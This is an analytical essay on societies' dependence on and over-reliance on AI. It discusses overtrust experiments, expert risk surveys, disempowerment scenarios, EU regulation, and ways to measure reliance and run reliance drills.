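In the classic study of over-reliance in an emergency, *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) asked volunteers to follow a robot to a meeting room. The robot guided half of them badly on the way. Smoke then filled the corridor and an alarm sounded. The robot pointed towards an exit at the back of the building, away from a doorway with exit signs. All 26 people in the main experiment followed it, including those it had guided badly a few minutes earlier.

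The researchers then made the robot's failures more obvious in some smaller follow-up studies. Bioscience Technology's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016) reports that, in total, 37 of 42 people followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit. According to CBS News, people started to doubt the robot when it made a blatant mistake during the emergency, but some still did what it indicated. Alan Wagner, one of the researchers, thought people credit such machines with more knowledge than the machines have.

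A simulated fire with forty-two participants cannot establish how a population would behave. Some participants may have followed the robot because they reasonably assumed that no university would let it lead them into danger. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), a later paper by the same group, says that the earlier studies left many factors unexplored and that realistic emergencies are difficult to stage, which is partly why the group turned to virtual reality.

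*Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) cites overtrust, along with legal and ethical worries, as a reason to build robots that keep out of people's way during an evacuation instead of leading them. But a working guide robot could help somebody lost in smoke. A ministry faces the same choice when it decides whether its AI system should issue evacuation orders in a flood or only show officials where the water is rising.

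The robot experiment also shows why a good warning label may not be enough. Half the volunteers had first-hand evidence that was better than any label could have given them, but they seem to have lacked a reason to think about it when the alarm went off. A ministry could give its officials such a reason by deciding beforehand which signs would make it stop following the system. For example, officials could agree to check any evacuation route against a paper flood map before they announce it.

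### What AI adds to warning and response

Refusing to use AI in emergencies would also lead to deaths, because AI can give people more time to prepare. Nearing and colleagues at Google trained an AI system to forecast river floods in places without gauges, and published the results in *Nature* in 2024. The countries with the fewest gauges tend to be the least able to afford more. The system's forecasts of extreme floods five days ahead were about as reliable as a leading global model's same-day estimates. Five days is long enough to move cattle, fill sandbags and send out boats.

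AI can also help when there are too many patients for the doctors. In a 2024 test by Williams and colleagues, GPT-4 compared the notes of 10,000 pairs of adult emergency department patients and picked out the more seriously ill patient 89 per cent of the time. On a smaller sample, it did about as well as a doctor. The records came from ordinary days at one hospital, so the test does not show how GPT-4 would handle earthquake injuries.

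Since February 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run an AI forecasting model alongside its older model, which calculates the weather from the laws of physics. The AI model is much faster, but it may err on a storm unlike any in its training data. If it does, forecasters can see that its forecast differs from the physics model's. However, both models start from the same estimate of the current atmosphere, so if a satellite fault distorts that estimate, both may be wrong at once.

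For the thirty-year water plan, this suggests that a ministry could gain most of AI's speed in an emergency without giving up its older methods. It would have to pay for both every year, even when the older methods seemed to contribute nothing. Many ministries will be tempted to stop funding the older methods unless a rule or a regular drill prevents it.

### Keeping a model on a local machine

A ministry could also keep an AI model on its own computers. People can download many models and run them offline. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in August 2025, needs 16 gigabytes of memory, which a good laptop has. A village clinic could run such a model on solar power while the phone network was down. People with no other source of advice could use it to learn, in the local language, how to treat dehydration or restart a pump.

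Nobody can switch off a downloaded copy of a model from abroad, and a surge in national demand cannot overload a laptop with one user. Customers of Fable 5 could not download it, because Anthropic kept the weights on machines it controlled. The next table gives a rough judgement of how well three kinds of backup would work.

| Backup | Power or network fails | Situation is new | Supplier or government withdraws AI | Too many people ask |
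|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another online AI system | No help | Little help | Helps if another government controls it | Some help |
| A local model | Helps, given a battery or generator | Little help | Helps | Helps |
| Manuals and practised staff | Help | Sometimes help | Help | Little help, since people are slow |

A local model's main weakness is the quality of its answers. It is usually smaller than the online system, so it tends to store fewer rare facts, such as the details of one country's aquifers. Its information also stops at the last update, so it will miss any later fall in well levels. In an emergency, the user may also be unable to check its answers by searching online, getting a second opinion or phoning an expert.

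This can make a local model worse than nothing, and a little arithmetic shows when. Let *q* be the chance that its answer is right, *G* the good that a right answer does and *L* the harm that a wrong one does. Let *k* be the share of wrong answers that people catch before acting on them. Compared with leaving the question alone, following the model is worthwhile if

$$qG > (1-q)(1-k)L.$$

Suppose a flood has contaminated a village well, and a health worker asks the model how much chlorine to add. Suppose the model gets the dose right 85 times in 100, and a wrong dose does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, because the villagers will trust the well and stop boiling their water. Over 100 wells, the right answers do 85 units of good and the wrong ones do 15 × 9, or 135, units of harm, so the villagers would be better off boiling their water and doing without the model.

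If the health worker uses chlorine test strips to catch half of the wrong doses, the harm falls to about 68 units and the model becomes worth using. The strips need to catch only a little over a third of the wrong doses to reach that point. They improve the reliability of the advice more than a somewhat better model would, because even a model that was right 89 times in 100 would do more harm than good without them.

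Other answers can't be checked quickly. If the ministry asks the local model how hard it can pump an emergency well field near the coast before seawater seeps in, it may not learn that the answer was wrong until the water tastes salty months later. The model's answer to such a question deserves little weight unless someone can compare it with an old survey or with the memory of a person who has pumped those wells before.

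Storing documents alongside the model lets people check more of its answers. The text of the English Wikipedia fits easily on an ordinary laptop, and the ministry could add its well records, pump manuals and hospital protocols. The model would then mainly help people find the right page, which they could read themselves. Even if the model failed completely, they would still have the documents.

A local copy gives the least protection when officials turn to it because they doubt the online system. Developers often train small models on the output of larger ones, so the copy may have inherited the same mistake. Officials would learn more by checking directly, for example by sending someone to measure the depth of the water in a well.

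## What expert surveys and scenarios say about dependence on AI

No country has tested how well it copes with all its AI systems switched off, so judgements about the overall danger rest on expert surveys and scenarios. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, is one of the few surveys to compare over-reliance with other AI risks. It used the Delphi method, in which researchers put the same questions to a panel several times and show each member the others' anonymous answers and reasons between rounds.

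The panel had 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. Members needed at least two years' work on AI risk or three substantial publications about it. They considered 24 risks, but each member rated severity only for risks within their own expertise. The panel included 111 people who claimed expertise in "overreliance and unsafe use" and 127 who claimed it in "loss of human agency and autonomy".

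According to MIT FutureTech, the group that ran the study, members were asked how likely each of five levels of harm was over the next five years. They divided 100 points among the levels. They did this once for "business as usual", in which nobody adds new safeguards against AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which governments and organisations make cost-effective efforts. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, including these two:

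| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under \$10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries | \$10,000 to \$1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | \$1 million to \$100 million |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | \$100 million to \$10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | \$100 billion or more |

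An expert who gave the five severity levels 5, 15, 40, 30 and 10 points would be estimating a mean severity of 3.25 and a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2030. The highest estimate was 21.5 per cent, for AI with dangerous capabilities.

Over-reliance ranked only 20th by severity. With pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10 per cent and none fell below 5 per cent. Neither over-reliance nor loss of agency was among the five, so the panel put each at between 5 and 10 per cent. Without mitigations, the figures would be somewhat higher but probably below 18 per cent, because mitigations lowered even the most responsive risks by only 8 to 10 percentage points.

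### Why over-reliance came both 8th and 20th

Panel members also each named the three risks that worried them most for the next five years. Over-reliance came 8th. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 per cent of the panel. The fifth-placed risk was chosen by 21.6 per cent, so at most about a fifth chose over-reliance.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* suggests two explanations for the gap. Members could choose any risk as a top concern, including risks outside their expertise, so they may have chosen risks that were simply on their minds. Or they may have cared about harms that the severity scale does not fully capture.

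The method of counting could also produce a gap between a risk's severity rank and how often experts name it among their top three. Suppose 20 experts in 100 rate a risk at 5 and the other 80 rate it at 2.5. The mean is 3.0, yet 20 per cent of the panel may name it among their top three. If everyone rates another risk at 3.4, it ranks higher on severity but may be in nobody's top three. The severity ranks may also rest on small differences, since the five most severe risks all had means between 3.44 and 3.49.

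The study's categories also divide the subject awkwardly. "Overreliance" includes emotional attachment to chatbots and criminals' abuse of users' trust, while handing key decisions to AI and losing the ability to think for oneself come under loss of agency. An expert worried about a ministry that lets AI plan its water supply could reasonably have picked either category, so votes for the same concern may have been split between them.

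### Whether a five-year scale can register a slow loss

For over-reliance, the most plausible explanation is that the scale misses something, because none of its ten kinds of harm is a loss of knowledge or skill. The ten are physical harm, infrastructure damage, property damage, financial loss, environmental damage, toxic content, unequal treatment, and harm to rights, democracy and privacy. If a country's last hydrologist retired in 2029, the loss would count only through any damage it caused before the autumn of 2030.

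Five years is also a short time for this kind of damage to appear. In the earlier example of staff turnover, after five years 66 per cent of the ministry's staff would still have experience of working without AI, compared with 19 per cent after twenty. The wrong aquifer figure in the thirty-year plan would not noticeably lower the water in the wells until ten years after the survey's five-year horizon.

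The researchers reasonably chose five years so that experts could base their answers on visible trends. They acknowledge that people may find it easier to picture a security disaster reaching one of the thresholds than a gradual social change. One panel member chose loss of agency as a top concern because "all the leverage for avoiding the worst case scenarios" might fall within the five years, even if the worst cases did not. An expert could therefore reasonably worry about a risk now and still give it a low severity score for 2030.

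One expert thought that generative AI is so close to accurate that people gradually stop being suspicious of it and then miss its large errors. Another expected organisations that buy AI to ignore effective safeguards because they have incentives to do so. Health care received a median rating of 4 out of 5 for its vulnerability to over-reliance.

### How far to trust the percentages

The 5 to 10 per cent chance of catastrophe from over-reliance includes financial losses smaller than the word "catastrophe" suggests. The threshold is \$100 billion over five years, or \$20 billion a year. If a billion people use AI, that is an average of \$20 per user per year, which someone could lose through bad tax advice or a few wasted purchases. The same percentage also covers a million deaths, which would be a very different event.

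Experts also seem to have counted losses differently. One considered minor harm from over-reliance unlikely because a single lawyer who files a brief with invented citations could cost a client \$10,000, which is only the bottom of the "minor" range. Another, writing about fraud, treated \$20 billion a year as the threshold for catastrophe, apparently by adding up losses worldwide and spreading the \$100 billion over five years. An expert who adds up worldwide losses will reach the higher levels much sooner than one who considers a single incident.

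MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, an online display of the results, describes its bars as the percentage of experts "who chose Catastrophic". But the experts divided points among all five levels, so a bar of 10 per cent would mean that they gave "Catastrophic" an average of 10 points. That average could come from a tenth of the panel being certain of catastrophe or from everyone thinking it unlikely.

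Dividing points among five boxes may itself have raised the low estimates. In 2005, Craig Fox and Robert Clemen reported that people who spread probability over a list of outcomes lean towards equal shares. Equal shares here would put 20 points on catastrophe. An expert who saw no chance of catastrophe but moved a quarter of the way towards equal shares would give it 5 points. None of the 24 risks fell below that level. The survey did not test for this effect, so nobody knows how large it was.

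If 24 risks each had a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even with mitigations, and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 71 per cent. The researchers warn against this calculation because the risks are probably correlated and the panel never estimated them jointly. Still, a reader who finds 71 per cent far too high has some reason to think the individual estimates are also too high.

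The researchers do not claim that the figures are well calibrated. They chose specialists in AI risk, who know more about each danger than general forecasters do but have no record of accurate predictions. Some members nominated themselves, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI risks may be more worried than their colleagues. The researchers invited 826 people, either directly or through other members, and 20 per cent of them completed the survey. About four-fifths of the members whose region was recorded came from Europe or North America.

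As a check, the researchers compared the panel's answers with those on forecasting platforms and found them broadly consistent, to within an order of magnitude. This is a loose standard, since an estimate of 7 per cent would count as consistent with a platform figure of either 1 or 50 per cent. Estimates from forecasting tournaments range from 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030, but for a much worse catastrophe that kills about 800 million people.

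Repeating the questions three times helps the panel correct misunderstandings, but it cannot reveal an error that everyone shares. One member noticed that mitigations shifted the estimates for over-reliance by about 5 points, and wondered how much of that shift came from a preference for round numbers. The ranking of risks and the experts' reasons are more informative than the percentages, though even the ranking gives little information about what happens after 2030.

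### The Elon University and Pew surveys

In *The Future of Human Agency* (Anderson and Rainie, 2023), Elon University and the Pew Research Center asked whether, by 2035, AI-powered systems would be designed to let people "easily be in control of most tech-aided decision-making" relevant to their lives. Of 540 respondents, 56 per cent said no and 44 per cent said yes.

The organisers invited the respondents, who were technology developers, business and policy leaders, researchers and activists. The organisers acknowledged that this was not a random sample of experts or of the public. A random sample of 540 would have a margin of error of about four percentage points, but none can be calculated here because nobody knows how the people who answered differed from those who did not. The respondents answered in the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release.

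The question was about design, which only partly determines whether people stay in control. A water-planning system could have an excellent override button that officials stop using because the system is usually right. "Most tech-aided decision-making" also includes both choosing a film and siting a dam, so a respondent who expected people to lose control of trivial choices but keep control of important ones could still answer no.

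Elon University's *Being Human in 2035* (2025) came closer to asking about dependence. It asked about 300 technology experts, again not a random sample, how AI would change twelve human traits over the following decade. They expected mostly negative change in nine, including people's willingness to think deeply about complex ideas, their sense of agency and their confidence in their own abilities. They expected mostly positive change in decision-making and problem-solving. These expectations could both be right if people come to make better decisions with AI and worse ones without it, though the survey did not ask about losing access.

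In 2026 Elon University published a collection of expert essays on human resilience. The essays can show why some experts are worried and what they would do about it. Counting the essays that express worry would not show how common the worry is, because experts with a warning to give are more likely to write an essay.

### Scenarios and the steps they depend on

A scenario can follow a process for as long as it takes, unlike a five-year survey. But a story with ten plausible steps may still be very unlikely as a whole, and vivid details can make it harder to notice which step matters most to the outcome. The three scenarios below all end with societies that cannot manage without AI, or can no longer direct it, but each depends on different events along the way.

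Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and firms need workers and customers. Once AI can fill these roles, institutions have less reason to look after people. This can happen without any AI system rebelling, and a ministry that automates its offices and a voter who follows an AI adviser may each be acting reasonably.

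In the dry country, for example, farmers can now resist an unfair pumping quota by refusing to plant, and the government has to listen because it needs the harvest. If AI-run farms grew all the food, the government could ignore a farmers' strike. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* uses the same argument to explain why AI might concentrate power even if governments and companies take sensible precautions.

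The argument depends on the claim that people's formal powers, such as votes and property, would weaken once nobody needed their work. Kulveit and colleagues point to states funded by oil revenue, which are often less responsive to their citizens than states funded by taxes. But Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and has kept them. Pensioners in most rich countries do little paid work but still have a great deal of political influence. People could also use AI advisers to notice that they were losing influence and organise against it.

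These are good objections to the claim that disempowerment would be automatic, but weaker ones to the claim that it could happen somewhere. No democracy has ever had to survive in a country that needed nobody's work, and pensioners live in countries that still need the work of other people.

*Slopworld 2035* (2025), by the blogger titotal, describes a scenario in which AI stays mediocre, but society trusts it too much and puts it in charge of work it does badly. Hype and lower costs would be enough to start this, but it would become seriously dangerous only if people kept trusting the systems after they failed.

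That step is doubtful where failures are quick and visible. A hospital whose AI misreads prescriptions will face lawsuits and lose patients to a rival that keeps its pharmacists. South Africa's government withdrew its draft AI policy within weeks of publishing it, after the draft turned out to cite fictitious journals. The scenario is more convincing for tasks like estimating groundwater, where bad work can go undetected for fifteen years.

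AI systems have also improved since titotal wrote *Slopworld 2035*, and the best of them now roughly match the best people at short-range forecasting. This makes a society run entirely by mediocre AI less likely, but there is still a danger from systems that are excellent at most tasks and mediocre at a few that nobody checks. *Slopworld 2035* and *Gradual Disempowerment* cannot both be right about the same task at the same time, because the first scenario depends on AI doing the work badly and the second depends on AI doing it well enough to replace people. Evidence that AI is improving therefore supports *Gradual Disempowerment* over *Slopworld 2035*.

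The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, with an "accumulative" one. In the accumulative scenario, AI worsens manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, distrust and economic disruption over many years. Each problem makes the others harder to deal with, until society collapses from a shock it could once have absorbed.

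AI-assisted attacks and dependence on AI can together overwhelm a country that could cope with either alone. Suppose a country suffers five serious failures a month in its power, water and phone networks and can repair ten. If attacks raise the number of failures to seven, or dependence lowers the number it can repair to six, the country can still keep up. If both happen, it falls behind by one repair a month and has 24 unrepaired failures after two years.

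The scenario depends on the backlog continuing to grow. The main objection is that people respond to a crisis. After a few months the government could hire electricians, ration power or ask its neighbours for help, and any of these might bring repairs back above seven a month. Collapse would require the problems that cause the failures to prevent the response as well, for example because the public no longer believed official warnings. Kasirzadeh's scenario includes such distrust, but it is unclear how strongly it would hold back a real government. The scenario is also hard to test, because most societies have several worsening problems at any time and very few collapse.

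### Whether dependence could do permanent harm by itself

The scenarios differ on whether dependence is a danger in its own right or mainly makes other dangers worse, and the dispute is partly about definitions. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a risk catastrophic if it affects about a tenth of the world's population but allows eventual recovery, and existential if humanity could never recover its full potential. They list "enfeeblement", in which people come to depend on AI for thinking they used to do themselves, among the risks that accumulate gradually. The Delphi panel's definition of catastrophe can include far smaller and temporary harms, so its percentages do not measure the chance of permanent harm.

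Sienicki and Sienicki, in their failure-mode analysis of October 2026, distinguish between human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and a permanent loss of people's influence over the future. They require a separate argument for each step towards any of these outcomes. Anyone who claims that a blackout of AI services would end civilisation has to explain both why it would do great damage and why nobody could rebuild afterwards. People live in many places under different conditions, and recovery would not have to reproduce today's institutions or technology.

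Extinction through dependence alone fairly clearly fails this test. Even if every city starved without its AI-run supply chains, some people who fish or farm for themselves would probably survive. Grey and Segerie cite earlier work that found irreversible collapse possible but extremely unlikely.

Permanent loss of influence is the hardest of the three to dismiss, because it could happen without a disaster and while people live comfortably. But Sienicki and Sienicki say that handing decisions to AI is not enough to establish that people have permanently lost influence. People may still have the right to take decisions back, other ways of making them, and institutions able to change the arrangement. Anyone arguing that the loss would be permanent has to show why all of these would stop working.

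If a society has the same chance of reversing its dependence on AI every decade, it will almost certainly do so eventually, however small that chance is. For example, if the chance is 20 per cent, the probability that the society is still dependent is about 11 per cent after a century (0.8 to the power of 10) and about 1 per cent after two centuries.

Now suppose that the chance halves every decade, from 20 per cent to 10, then 5, and so on. The chance that the society never recovers is

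$$(1-0.2)(1-0.1)(1-0.05)(1-0.025)\cdots \approx 0.65.$$

When $p_t$, the chance of recovery in decade $t$, is always below 1, permanent dependence has a probability above zero only if the sum of all the $p_t$ is finite. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether, and how fast, recovery gets harder with time.

There are reasons to think that dependence on AI would be hard to reverse. The people who remember how to do the work without it retire and die. In the knowledge-collapse model, people also have less reason to learn when the stock of knowledge is low. Kulveit and colleagues add that the institutions that would have to reverse the change would be relying on AI too. People born after the change might not want to reverse it.

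Surviving books and measurements would help recovery, as would people who learn difficult things for pleasure. Countries would probably not all become equally dependent, so one that kept its engineers could train another's. A serious failure would also sharply raise the chance of recovery. A dry reservoir, for example, would give a ministry a strong reason to hire hydrologists. The model leaves out these sudden increases, which are the strongest reason to doubt that $p_t$ would fall steadily towards zero. They would not occur if dependence never caused a visible failure.

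This evidence does not establish that dependence alone would permanently cripple humanity, because it does not show that societies would fail to recover. The case that dependence worsens other dangers is much stronger, and that effect could still be very large. As an invented example, suppose a war destroys most of the world's data centres, and the chance of never recovering is 1 in 1,000 for societies that kept their fallback capacity and 1 in 20 for dependent ones. Dependence would then make permanent collapse after such a war fifty times as likely, even if it did not make war itself more likely.

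### What these sources leave unforecast

Survey respondents forecast how bad AI's effects might be and how designers will build AI systems. The surveys include far fewer estimates of the quantities that would settle the argument about recovery.

| Quantity | Estimate in the surveys and scenarios above |
|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophic harm from over-reliance by 2030 | 5 to 10 per cent with pragmatic mitigations, from the Delphi panel |
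| Whether AI systems in 2035 will let people easily control most decisions they assist | 56 per cent of Elon and Pew's respondents said no |
| Time a ministry or hospital would need to resume its work without AI | None |
| Share of staff in 2035 who could do their jobs without AI | None |
| Chance that a dependent society would rebuild its own capacity within a decade | None |

The most useful of the missing forecasts would be of how long it takes to resume work after losing an AI system. A forecaster would need a precise question, such as: if the water ministry lost its AI system without warning, how many days would it take to issue 90 per cent of its usual allocations with no more than an agreed number of mistakes? Unlike a forecast about 2056, this one could be scored within months if the ministry switched the system off and counted the days.

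The answer can also be compared with how long the country can wait. Suppose it has 120 days of grain stored and depends on an AI system for food deliveries. If officials needed 60 days to get deliveries moving by hand, losing the system would be expensive and frightening, but the grain would last. If they needed 200 days, the grain would run out 80 days too soon. An expert asked for the chance of a catastrophe has to guess both numbers and combine them into one percentage, and a government reading that percentage cannot tell whether it needs more grain or more people who know how to move it.

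## What has been proposed to limit dependence on AI

Governments have mostly asked that people be able to overrule an AI system, and much less often that they be able to manage without one. Some official documents impose legal duties, while others only summarise evidence or offer advice.

### Official reports and legal duties

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 experts wrote with the backing of over 30 governments, imposes no duties. It also makes no specific policy recommendations, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' page *International AI safety report 2026*. The report treats reliance as a question of autonomy, meaning people's ability to set goals that reflect their own values and act on them. On this view, a minister who can no longer follow or check a plan has lost some autonomy, even if the plan is good.

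The report cites an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI help. They corrected the AI's mistakes less often when a correction took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI. The report also says that clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI fell by 6 per cent after three months of using it. This figure appears to come from the Polish colonoscopy study, where the detection rate fell by 6 percentage points, or about a fifth of its earlier level. The Norwegian trial that found no significant loss was published four months after the report.

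The paper lists remedies that include holding people more accountable for decisions, teaching them how AI works, and testing whether they notice its mistakes. It warns that people hand work to AI for convenience, so forcing them to work without it would remove some of that benefit. It calls the wider effects on society "highly speculative" and says there are no good methods for measuring them.

The EU's AI Act creates binding duties, but the relevant ones do not yet apply. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires suppliers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The supplier must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system automatically or too much. Two competent people must separately confirm a remote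 biometric identification before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for policing and border control.

The EU has postponed these duties, which were due to apply from August 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

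Even in an EU country, the thirty-year water plan might fall outside Article 14. The list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the supply of water, which would cover a system that controls pumps, but a system that only advises where to build dams is less clearly covered. A stop button is also of little use to a ministry that no longer has staff who can do the work without the system.

The duty to keep people aware of automation bias is also hard to enforce. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on suppliers neglects other causes of the bias, such as the setting in which people use the system. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) expects tests to range from simple checklists to expensive experiments. An inspector could use a checklist to confirm that the manual contains a warning, but would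 have to test officials with deliberate mistakes to find out whether they catch them.

Banks and other financial firms have stricter duties under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. They must keep a register of their technology contracts and have exit plans for services that support critical functions. In November 2025 supervisors used data from those registers to choose the suppliers they would oversee directly, as ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains. They chose 19, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*.

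DORA is about keeping services secure and running and does not cover whether a model's advice is right. Ten banks could run the same model on ten different clouds, each with a sound exit plan, and all misjudge the same loan. The Bank for International Settlements' *Financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* lists dependence on a few suppliers and the widespread use of similar models and training data as separate dangers.

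The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates financial regulators across countries but can only advise them. Its *Monitoring adoption of artificial intelligence and related vulnerabilities in the financial sector* (2025) suggests indicators that authorities could track. Its case study looks at how critical the AI suppliers are, how concentrated the market is and how easily a firm could switch suppliers. The FSB concedes that dependence on these suppliers is particularly difficult to monitor because data are scarce and AI systems keep changing.

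### Proposals for "epistemic agents"

*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) is about systems that seek knowledge on their own and thereby change what other people can find out. For example, an AI archivist that keeps reorganising a country's records affects which of them anyone will read in twenty years.

They worry that such agents, by answering questions before anyone asks them, could weaken curiosity as well as the skills people hand over. They describe curiosity as noticing a gap in one's knowledge and framing a question about it. If the ministry's system reports every morning on the wells it considers important, officials may stop wondering about the others. And if most people use agents with overlapping training data and similar objectives, people could become more alike in how they frame problems and judge evidence, as well as in the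 answers they accept.

Marchal and colleagues want agents to have three properties:

- **Competence.** An agent should separate established fact from inference, opinion and speculation, and be able to explain why experts disagree. When one fact changes, it should update the others that depend on it.
- **Falsifiability.** It should set out its evidence and reasoning so that somebody can show it to be wrong, and name the conditions under which its conclusion would no longer hold.
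- **Virtuous behaviour.** It should be truthful, admit the limits of its knowledge and revise its conclusions when the evidence changes.

Some proposals call for changes outside the models. AI agents would carry verifiable credentials and log their exchanges with one another. Developers would publish significant corrections. Libraries and universities would maintain "knowledge sanctuaries", which are protected reference collections vetted by people.

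Nobody has tested this programme as a whole, and parts of it depend on research that may not succeed. A model's written reasoning can be a plausible explanation produced after it has reached its answer, and Marchal and colleagues accept that methods for seeing how it actually got there may not work on the largest models. The researchers all work at Google, which develops such systems, and they say more about making agents trustworthy than about when not to use them.

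### How to measure over-reliance

The obvious measure of reliance is how often people accept the system's advice. Suppose two offices each ask 100 questions of a system that answers 80 correctly.

| | Right advice accepted | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern office | 76 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Southern office | 62 | 18 | 18 | 2 |

Both offices accept 80 answers, but the northern office accepts only a fifth of the wrong ones and rejects a twentieth of the right ones. The southern office accepts nine-tenths of the wrong answers, which is over-reliance, and rejects almost a quarter of the right ones, which is under-reliance. Telling the southern staff to trust the system less could easily lead them to reject even more right answers.

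An acceptance rate also counts cases where the official already agreed with the system. Ibrahim and colleagues describe two measures that avoid this by recording people's own answers first. The "switch fraction" is how often people change their answer to the system's. For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{AI's estimate} - \text{first estimate}}.$$

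Suppose an official first estimates the aquifer's yearly refill at 40 million cubic metres, then sees the system's estimate of 60 and settles on 55. She has given the advice a weight of 0.75. Whether that is too much depends on how accurate she and the system are. If their errors are independent and the system's are typically half the size of hers, the best weight is 0.8, so she is about right. If the errors are independent but typically the same size, the best weight is 0.5 and she has over-relied.

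People who work with a chatbot often don't form an answer of their own first that researchers could record. An official who drafts a plan over forty exchanges, for example, may adopt the chatbot's framing early and reject its wording later. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore suggest measuring how much of the AI's text survives into the final version, whether users open the sources, and how reliance varies when researchers plant errors. Comparing texts is easy, but it doesn't show whether someone checked a paragraph before keeping it or never read it.

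Another proposal is to judge reliance by its results, if necessary days or weeks later. That won't work for a thirty-year plan, so the ministry would have to keep records of what its staff checked and plant errors to see whether they notice them.

Tests for dependence on AI need to measure how well people work without it. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) points out that people's results with AI can improve while their ability to do similar work alone declines. If a ministry's accuracy rose from 80 to 92 per cent with AI but fell from 75 to 60 per cent without it, a manager who saw only the first pair of figures would miss the decline.

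### Traceable sources

Linking each claim to its source document is an easy way to catch invented or unsupported claims. Marchal and colleagues propose adding a signed record of who produced a document, with what system and on whose authority. If five government documents gave the same refill figure, good records of this kind could show that four had copied it from the first.

Such records would also make it easier to track people, and they would have gaps if a large developer refused to take part. They show where a claim came from but not whether it is true, and somebody still has to read the source. The Pew Research Center followed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked on a link in Google's AI summary in about 1 per cent of visits to pages with a summary. Officials preparing a plan are likely to check sources more often than people searching casually,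 but probably only if checking is part of somebody's job.

Explanations have a similar weakness, because people may ignore a long one or trust the system more just because it gave one. But they can still help. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues gave people mazes to solve with AI advice, and found that explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the answer much easier than solving the maze. For the aquifer, a map of the well readings might be more useful than three paragraphs of argument.

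### Independent models and human experts

A country can protect itself against losing access to one AI model by having a second. In September 2025, for example, Swiss public institutions released Apertus, a language model that anyone can download. Training such a model costs far more than subscribing to one. Apertus was also trained largely on public web text, like its rivals, and models from different developers often make the same mistakes, so a second model may repeat the first one's error. A ministry that doubts an AI's estimate of how fast a water supply refills could check it better with a hydrologist who has her own measurements.

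One proposal is to have human reviewers reach their own conclusions before they see the AI system's. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists rated 82 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestions were right, but only 46 per cent when they were wrong. Less experienced radiologists did much worse, so expertise helped, but it did not make the experienced radiologists an independent check on the system.

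Human review can also become a formality when there is too much to review. The economist Johannes Walter says in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea." If one official has to approve water allocations for 2,000 farms in an eight-hour day, she has about 14 seconds for each and can do little except click "approve".

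She could instead pick ten farms at random each day and work out their allocations by hand. If 5 per cent of the system's allocations were wrong, she would have a 40 per cent chance of coming across a wrong one in a day and a 92 per cent chance in a five-day week. She would miss very rare errors, and most farms would get no human review. But the ministry would learn roughly how often the system was wrong, and she would keep practising the work.

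Requiring full human review everywhere also takes up experts' time. Many European screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. In Sweden's MASAI trial, with more than 80,000 women, an AI system picked out the scans that needed two readers and sent the rest to one. Early results in 2023 showed that radiologists had 44 per cent fewer readings to do and found at least as many cancers. Requiring two human readers for every scan would have taken time that radiologists could spend on other patients.

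### Exercises with faulty AI and without AI

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes planting mistakes in an AI system's advice to see if people catch them. The organisation running the drill first decides what kind of mistake to plant and whether doing so is safe. Afterwards it checks that no harm resulted, tells the staff what happened and helps those who missed the mistake, starting with a simple warning. For example, a hospital might plant an error in an AI-drafted email to a patient and stop the email before it goes out.

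Some jobs are too dangerous for drills on the working system. For nuclear command, Hunter and colleagues would run drills only in a dedicated training environment. Drills elsewhere could make staff anxious, teach them to reject good advice, or drive them to chatbots that their employer doesn't monitor.

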